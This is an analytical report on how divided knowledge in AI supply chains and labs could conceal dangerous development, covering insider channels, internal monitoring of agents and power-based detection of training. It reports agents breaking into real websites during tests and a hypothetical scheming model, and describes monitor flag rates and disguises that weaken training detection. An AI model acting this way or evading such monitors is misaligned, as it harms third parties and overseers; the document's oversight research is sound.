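# How divided knowledge hides dangerous AI development, and what partial observers could detect and report

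## Who takes part in building an advanced AI model, and what there is to catch

An advanced AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A company sets these weights by training the network on text, code and other data. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Chip designers, cloud companies, contract graders, hired testers and government institutes each do part of the work, and separate teams inside the company handle other parts. Compartmentalization means dividing knowledge so that each person or firm holds only a part, whether by design or as a result of how the work is split. A partial observer is anyone who sees some of a project but not all of it. If a project became dangerous, its partial observers might be the only people in a position to notice, but they could easily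 miss the danger or not know whom to tell.

### From chips to release

The developer, the company that trains the model, rents most of its computing power from compute providers, which supply chips, cloud servers or data centres. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes one such supply chain in unusual detail. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spending at least $542 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has also agreed to use up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Anthropic is now setting up its own data centres too, for which outside partners find the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic's own software distributes its jobs over four makes of chip in several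 clouds, so a single supplier probably hosts only some of the work. The company built this software to cut costs and avoid depending on any one supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's rivals, investors and customers, and Anthropic warns that they may "gain insight" into its business.

The developer's researchers and engineers use these machines to run pretraining, the long first phase in which software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) in the summary of training content it published for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act. The text came from public sources, partner organisations, human writers and other software. Anthropic describes a similar mix in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's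 report, published when a model is released, on how it tested the model and what safeguards it added.

A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one and involves data workers, usually contractors, who write, label or grade training material. Anthropic recruits them through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the going rate for a civil rights attorney. Others are underemployed writers or laid-off professionals, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor, a platform whose customers have included both OpenAI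 and Anthropic, says it has about 30,000 professionals active each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). One worker in that article, under the pseudonym Katya, never learned whose model she was training, and her managers spoke only of "the client".

Red-teamers then test the model for weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. Some are employees and some are outsiders, and part of the work is now automated. OpenAI mentions automated red-teaming in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, as well as internal and external attempts to get round the model's restrictions. Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, such as the research group METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of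 the two Claude models in-house and gave outside testers various iterations, with or without harmlessness training. Developers save "snapshots" of a model throughout training and also keep a "helpful-only" variant with no safeguards, so a tester's findings hold for the version the tester received and may not hold for others.

By this time the company may already be using the model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of this that developers have published or let slip. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used their coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The users at this stage are the developer's own employees. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps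 in AI Regulation* that the versions they use often have fewer safeguards than a public product and far more access, sometimes including the company's code and the power to launch new training runs. An internal-only model is one that the developer uses but has not released.

After a model is released, customers complain about it, academics test it and journalists ask questions, whether or not the developer wants them to. Internal use produces no such signals, so most of the difficulty of detection lies in the steps before release.

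### What an observer might want to catch

"Dangerous development" covers at least five situations, several of them legal. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a convenient standard because it directly addresses the most advanced models. The law, as archived in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines "catastrophic risk", its central concept, roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

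A developer might find that its model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and not disclose it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model. Before release, the developer only has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The act therefore allows a developer to say nothing publicly about an unreleased model, though it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer may also be unable to tell whether its model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes one of its own weapons thresholds.

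AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, may act outside the limits people set for them. An agent might leave its test environment, for example, or break into a stranger's computer. A person who broke into a computer on purpose would usually be committing a crime, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, commits one when an agent does it unprompted. The duty to report is also narrow. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its own developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In its bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed limiting some incident categories to actual harm among the changes that responded to the bill's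 opponents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Kwon and Casper read it as requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved.

Heavy internal use of an unreleased model is legal, and developers are racing to do it. Charnock and colleagues note that a flawed or compromised model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found that neither state defines the word. They think the EU's AI Act probably covers internal use too, though this is untested, and the detailed model reports are due only when a developer puts a model on the market.

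The law is strongest against broken safety promises, but it covers only some of them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they may rewrite it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Promises made elsewhere, such as to staff, matter under the act only if the company makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its handling of that risk. The committee's analysis gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. That is about eleven minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

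Finally, a developer might hide the fact that a project exists. Firms in most industries keep new products secret, and no general rule forbids AI developers from doing the same. New York makes large developers register before they develop a frontier model in the state, but the register lists companies, not their internal systems. California has no register. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in one proposed federal bill. Officials could demand code and weights from any developer the bill covers, but they would first have to know that the developer was covered, and they would have no reason to ask if its system were purely internal.

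### How the knowledge comes apart

Four mechanisms divide what people know about such projects, and they call for different remedies.

Under need-to-know access, people see a project's information only if their task requires it. Developers apply versions of this rule to their own staff, and governments use it too. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on internal use to personnel "with a specific need to know", so very few officials could compare one company's report with another's.

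Contracts have a similar effect across company boundaries. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person or firm from revealing what they learn at work, and can bind suppliers and testers as well as employees. Before Katya could start, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Ordinary division of labour can keep people from seeing the whole project without a secrecy rule or a signed agreement. In Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria, which then went to reviewers further down the line. Someone who spends hours on a single marking scheme has little reason to ask what the combined work is for. This may well be the most effective way to divide knowledge, because no one is keeping a secret that a court or regulator could order them to disclose, so somebody would have to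 piece the information together.

Redaction comes last, after someone inside the company has put the full account together. SB 53 lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, which covers all of its models. Omitting information can have much the same effect. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in an earlier Anthropic system card, partly because those results depend on internal testing systems. The practice is common across the industry, and on some points the card gave more detail than OpenAI's and Google's did.

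Most of this division exists because big projects need specialists and companies protect designs that cost them billions, not because anyone is hiding danger. Some secrecy also serves safety. Charnock and colleagues accept that a public description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get round them, and that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research might push competitors to speed up. They think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to trusted outsiders. For a partial observer, being told little about a project is therefore very weak evidence that it is dangerous, because a data worker would hear about "the client" on a harmless project as well as an alarming one.

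### The right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published on 4 June 2024, gave the debate about what insiders should be free to reveal its present shape. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously. They argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight of these companies, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But they said that confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower protection is little help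 because it covers illegal activity and many of the risks break no law.

Hilton and colleagues asked companies to commit to dropping agreements that forbid risk-related criticism and to setting up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism that respects trade secrets, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use a proper anonymous channel if one exists.

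William Saunders, one of the signatories of the letter, told TIME that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI in order to keep the right to sell his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign and believed that he was giving up millions of dollars. OpenAI abandoned the policy after the news site Vox reported on it. The company responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members and safety staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that safety work there depends on trust: "everyone we work with has to know we will keep their confidences". Achiam has a point, since people who expect leaks write less down and include fewer colleagues in discussions, which divides knowledge further. But his argument holds only if the people who receive the confidences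 act on them, and Saunders doubted that OpenAI's leadership would.

A year later, an expert group convened by California's governor made much of the same argument as the letter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. SB 53 followed within months and protects some employees who report.

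However, the letter's signatories seem to assume that employees could report what their companies know, which does not follow. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption in a scenario written to test the US government's readiness for an AI emergency. In it, worried employees already understand that a new system threatens national security but have no one to call. Kwon and Casper come closer to the difficulty when they observe that whistleblowing depends on insiders first recognising a problem.

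Each insider or supplier involved in building an advanced AI model may know too little to recognise a danger alone. Suppose a cloud engineer sees one customer's load double in a month, a data worker spends a week grading answers about how to avoid monitoring software, and an outside evaluator receives a model that seems weaker than the one its developer's staff talk about. Each can think of an innocent explanation, and each has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Even if all three had the full right to warn others, they would have almost nothing to report.

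## How AI companies divide knowledge among their own staff

A developer's own employees probably know far more about its models than outside data workers or cloud engineers do. How much more depends on the company's need-to-know rules, which OpenAI calls "tenting".

### Inside and outside the tent

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, described the company's practice of "tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that story, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI "reads in" selected staff to a project and bars everyone else from seeing its code or data. Staff inside the tent may not discuss the project with colleagues outside it. McKay notes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that the policy also limits who can talk about projects in shared spaces. OpenAI used tenting while it was building o1, an early "reasoning"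 model that works through a problem at length before answering. One person told the newspaper that at first "you either had everything or nothing". Later the company began giving people access to only the things they needed.

AI companies do much of this dividing through software. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote that the whole company ran on the chat program Slack and that he received about ten emails while there. OpenAI split Slack into workspaces with layered permissions, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, so what employees could know depended largely on their account settings. The company kept its revenue and spending figures "closely guarded", according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. French-Owen regularly learned news about OpenAI from the press before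 the company told its staff.

OpenAI backs these rules with stricter vetting, fingerprint scanners at sensitive labs, and internal systems that block internet connections by default. In October 2026 it also parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

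Tenting seems to have closed off some important projects at OpenAI, but an engineer could otherwise read a great deal. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, some of them sensitive (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Their account is compatible with OpenAI's response that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

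By its own account, Anthropic shares its risk documents widely among staff but restricts access to model weights. It let its technical employees read the passages it had blacked out of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), and it gives all full-time staff the unredacted version of its safety roadmap. An ordinary engineer at Anthropic can therefore probably read far more of the company's thinking about its own risks than the public can. Under the security controls listed in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), an employee needs a second employee's approval to access the weights. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company also gave METR's outside researchers employee-level access to internal systems.

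### What an employee actually learns

Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has tried to estimate how much useful information people get from working at a leading AI company. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders ask how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be worth as much as such a job, counting only information that helps make AI go well. Buck's median guess is two and a half months. Company staff Buck asked gave similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey.

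Buck and Anders think that, even with compartmentalization, a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. That still leaves a good deal the employee never hears. Insiders learn most about how the company trains models to behave, what goes wrong in that training, and how colleagues react to evidence of trouble. They have less of an advantage in knowing what new models can do, because competition now pushes companies to release quickly, though there have been large exceptions. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for around ten months.

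The figure of two and a half months is an average over everything a researcher might find useful, while the question here is whether an employee would notice one hidden danger. The average can be small even when a single tented project holds something very important. Buck also hears a lot of industry gossip from friends, so an outsider without such friends would gain more from the job. The essay is better evidence that most of these companies' secrets are unimportant for safety than that all of them are.

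Employees sometimes lack information even though no one is withholding it. When French-Owen asked for the next quarter's roadmap, he was told there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. In a company run this way, even the executives may not know everything that is going on.

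Buck and Anders expect the insider's advantage to grow if one company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, since it would then feel less pressure to release its best model. Anthropic's "Model 2", which outsiders know about only because the company disclosed it, fits part of that description. Anthropic uses it heavily in-house and has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to release. On a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause in 62.8% of them, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to figures from the company's August report given in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Thezvi considers it plausible that Model 2 is a specialised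 research tool, and also that Anthropic is wary of what outsiders would do with it.

### Why companies keep secrets from their own people

Theft of the weights is the most serious worry. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy, and the thief could train away the safety measures or use the model to automate their own AI research, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Companies do not think they can stop every such thief. Anthropic's February report says its security is not built to withstand nation-state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The think tank RAND similarly concluded that stopping state attackers may be impossible without government help, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for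 a Centralized AGI Project*. A company that can't defend itself against capable insiders can at least limit how many there are, which is a good argument for need-to-know access, even among colleagues.

Espionage is also a real concern. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. People who spoke to Reuters said some OpenAI staff had been complaining about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and several came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. These insiders wanted less openness. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of the Reuters sources said it moved a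 quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

The commercial case for tenting is weaker than it looks. OpenAI reportedly tightened its rules faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers, a technique known as distillation. But distillation needs only access to the public product, so tenting would not prevent it. Buck and Anders also doubt that the leading companies have much "secret sauce", because models with downloadable weights are close behind. Still, a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money, and o1's training method did stay secret for a while.

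Some findings are dangerous to publish, regardless of who owns them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and the company cuts passages from its risk reports that it thinks would assist misuse. Delaney and colleagues would keep a company's defences against its own staff confidential for the same reason. The risk of misuse justifies withholding information from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a colleague on the safety team. Anthropic's practice of showing redacted text to technical staff suggests that it agrees.

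### What the secrecy costs

A tented project loses the casual scrutiny that most engineering work gets, because people on other teams who might have asked why a test result looked odd never see it. People at OpenAI told the Financial Times that tenting had made it harder for teams to work together and had slowed them down. The company notices these problems because they affect output, but missed errors are harder to count.

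Safety staff most need a view across projects, but they may get it late. The reporting on tenting does not make clear whether OpenAI told its safety researchers about o1 from the start. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which now holds a formal review before it uses a new model internally. As thezvi describes it, this review is much shorter than the full assessment and consists mostly of discussions among key people. Most or all of the evidence comes from older snapshots, so the reviewers are judging a model that nobody has yet tested in its final form. This problem is due more to haste than to secrecy. Anthropic did limit Model 2's internal deployment at first to places with better controls. A need-to-know rule that kept the reviewers out until the last week would make the problem worse.

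According to thezvi, Elon Musk said that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. That might work where staff can see each other's work, but if a project were tented, only the people inside the tent would be in a position to take that responsibility.

### When agents do the work

Anthropic's February report lists employees' everyday use of Claude among its safeguards, because employees who notice strange behaviour routinely flag it with a thumbs-down button or in dedicated Slack channels. This safeguard depends on people watching what Claude does, and they are watching less. Most users let Claude's coding agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking them first. When the agent does ask for approval, Anthropic says the review "appears to be weak", even against crude attempts to disguise a command, because nearly all such checks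 find nothing and users have grown careless. By August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blogger thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the code review either.

Software has taken over much of the monitoring. In February an AI supervisor was checking at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week, and other models discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest. A human researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. By August the number of full transcripts read had risen to about 50 a week.

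Several authors think the trend toward automating AI research is dangerous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that unknowingly automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that hides its real aims. Delaney and colleagues warn that automated research could move too fast for people to oversee. Automation would also help a manager who wanted to hide a training project. Such a project once needed a team of engineers, any of whom might object or talk, but with capable agents it might need only a handful.

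Each person now sees a smaller share of the work, but the number of potential witnesses has not obviously fallen. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there. Agents also leave written records, which a company can search as it never could its engineers' conversations. Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which all critical AI development is logged centrally and AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying conduct by humans as well as models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026 the company extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also promises to closely monitor models in internal use. There is some reason to think such monitoring works. Anthropic's system caught 91%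 of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle, and all 37 in a simpler set from the UK's AI Security Institute, though a real attack might look different.

Records are useful only if someone looks at them in time. Anthropic's logs allowed it to discover that its models had broken into real websites during tests, but the logs had not triggered an alarm, and Anthropic found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old evaluations. It also matters who receives an alarm. An engineer who sees something wrong can refuse to continue or go to a regulator, while an automated flag goes to a few of the company's own researchers, under rules the company wrote. Automation may well leave the developer knowing more about what happens inside its systems while fewer individuals know enough to tell anyone else.

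### Moving a warning upward without opening the tent

No good argument for secrecy requires a company to keep bad news from its own leadership. Hastings-Woodhouse describes in some detail how warnings could be passed on in a hypothetical US government project to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). Much of the design would also fit a private company.

It starts with required escalation. Technical teams would have to report at fixed intervals, every time they scaled up training by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders and to separate audit and risk-monitoring teams. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping work. Junior engineers wouldn't have to decide whether something is alarming enough to mention, which helps a lot when they see only part of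 the project. Required escalation can't catch a danger that nobody thought to list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

Disagreements need a different route. Many government agencies have dissent channels, but some do little more than inform leaders that an employee objects. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers channels that must resolve the objection, and takes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's as the model. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the technical objection, and the employee can appeal its decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let employees stay anonymous by sending a surrogate to argue for them, because fear of retaliation has often kept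 people from using such channels. Tenting makes the panel hard to staff, since its members must be independent of the project but know enough about it to judge. A company would have to choose them and clear them for access before any dispute arose.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety promises. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the policy behind the anonymous line does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. The line does seem to be open to outside research partners and evaluators as well as employees. A concern about something dangerous that did not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy would have to go through the forum,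 and Anthropic has not publicly committed to resolving concerns raised there.

The boldest of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The employee would go to one designated contact, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its assembly-line workers a similar power with a cord that stops production. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a disgruntled employee or a spy could abuse this power. A more cautious version would only let staff request a pause and would guarantee them a quick answer. A company worried about rivals could probably tolerate losing an hour of training to a false alarm.

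Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an audit team that reports to the board of directors and is independent of senior management. Banks and most listed companies already have one. The auditors would examine whether the company's risk controls work, and could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett does not discuss tented companies, but there the auditors could also be cleared to enter every tent and compare what they find. Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. Auditors also need a board that wants to know what they find. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help oversee the company, had the authority to order an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it.

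All of these warnings stay inside the company. Delaney and colleagues want some of the information to reach regulators, and propose one format for reports on internal use of models that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that doing so was safe. Reporting at that point matters because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The report would cover what the model can do, what misbehaviour the company has seen, what systems the model can reach and how much of the company's research it is doing. Material on threats from insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex.

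This addresses most of the security concerns, since a regulator can read the annex without a competitor or thief seeing it, provided the regulator's own systems are secure. The weakness is that the company still writes the report, and Delaney and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for a developer's risk plan. Their annex would at least include the number of people with each level of access, which is hard to misrepresent. An official could use that number to see how few employees were in a position to notice if something went wrong.

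## What chip makers, cloud providers and data centres can see

Even a project that only a handful of employees know about needs chips, electricity and a building, and developers get most of these from other companies. Those suppliers can measure a project's size fairly well but learn very little about its content.

### What suppliers learn by doing business

A chip maker knows who ordered its chips and how many. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. After delivery, the maker hears mostly about repairs and software problems, and the buyer may rent out or resell the chips.

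Some data-centre owners rent out only space and power. They know the tenant, the size of the electricity supply and how much power the machines draw, but usually have no access to the machines.

A cloud provider, which also owns the machines, sees the most. It needs the customer's name and payment details, the number and type of chips, and the dates to send a bill. It also records power, temperature, hardware faults and the volume of data moving between machines to keep everything running. The traffic alone can suggest what the chips are being used for, because thousands of chips training one model exchange results constantly, while chips that answer users' questions mostly handle many small, separate requests.

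None of these records contain the customer's code, its training data or the purpose of the work. Power readings, for example, look much the same whether a model is learning biology or chess. A cloud company could sometimes inspect the code and data, because it controls the building and often the software that the customer's programs run on. But contracts usually forbid this, and many customers encrypt their data. Some chips now support "confidential computing", which shields data even while the chip is processing it. The model's abilities are harder still to see, since even its developer has to test for them.

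### Telling training from serving

A provider can estimate the scale of a customer's work by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time they run. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect the power supply. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might reach 40% of that. At this rate, 16,000 chips would take about six months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A provider can therefore work out whether a customer could have crossed the threshold with the chips it rented, but it can't tell from the bill whether those chips ran one job or many.

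It helps to know whether the chips are training a model or serving one, which means running a finished model to answer requests (also called inference). The same review describes training as a steady industrial load, with thousands of chips near full power for days or months. The load from serving rises and falls with demand. Providers have a commercial reason to care about the difference, because they often install more servers than their power supply could run at full load, expecting that the servers won't all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres that found only about 3% spare power available for this with training, where the servers peak together, and about 21% with serving.

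Three recent studies measured how well a computer can make this distinction. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that a chip reports about itself once a second, and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43% when the training was disguised in the most effective way. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

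Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the training software changed the model's weights. The chip draws less power at that moment, probably because it is waiting on its memory, and serving has no equivalent step. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training in four ways, a detector prepared for disguises caught at least 99% of the training under three of them and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least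 98%.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how well AI training can be detected from a single power meter on a whole building. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, and detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms daily. Pooling a day's readings worked much better, catching at least 87% of runs under the strongest disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, that disguise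 required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how accurate a cloud company's own monitoring would be today. Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data centre, and their meter detects a regular rhythm that other kinds of work can also produce. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their three kinds of training also did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces large numbers of answers and software rewards the good ones. Producing those answers is the same work as serving, so the more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less a provider is likely to learn from distinguishing training from serving. However, a provider has better access than the outside inspectors considered in these studies, because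 it owns the building and can put a meter where it likes.

### Why scale is a weak guide to danger

A provider may establish that a customer is training a very large model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that regulators should use the amount of computing as a first filter to pick out models that deserve testing, not as a measure of risk. Current laws mostly use it this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and also allows the European Commission to designate smaller models.

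Compute thresholds may be unreliable even as a filter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high. A colleague confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. If these figures are right, most of these models fall outside SB 53, including its duty to publish a risk summary on release. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company could publish nothing about an equally capable model. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these Claude models.

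Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had thought that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s to train. After Kaplan's article he cut this to 25,000, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A revision that large matters to anyone trying to judge a project from its hardware. Nesov works partly from prices and likely profit margins. A cloud provider would know the number of chips exactly, but would still have to guess how many were used for the model and how efficiently.

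Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, well below the European threshold too. A model's danger also depends on its safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

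Lowering the thresholds would give regulators more models to oversee, and the number is already expected to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI notes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would leave out more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes. No single threshold will solve both problems, though from 2027 California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the state's definitions need updating.

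Scale still indicates who could be training the most capable model at a given moment. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the statement about "most" Claude models doesn't rule out that the strongest ones used more. But Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on this measure, though Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it that way. Loss is more informative about the model than the size of the computer is, but compute providers can't see it. If governments adopt such limits, they will depend more on what developers tell them, and suppliers will be less able to check it.

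### One customer, several suppliers

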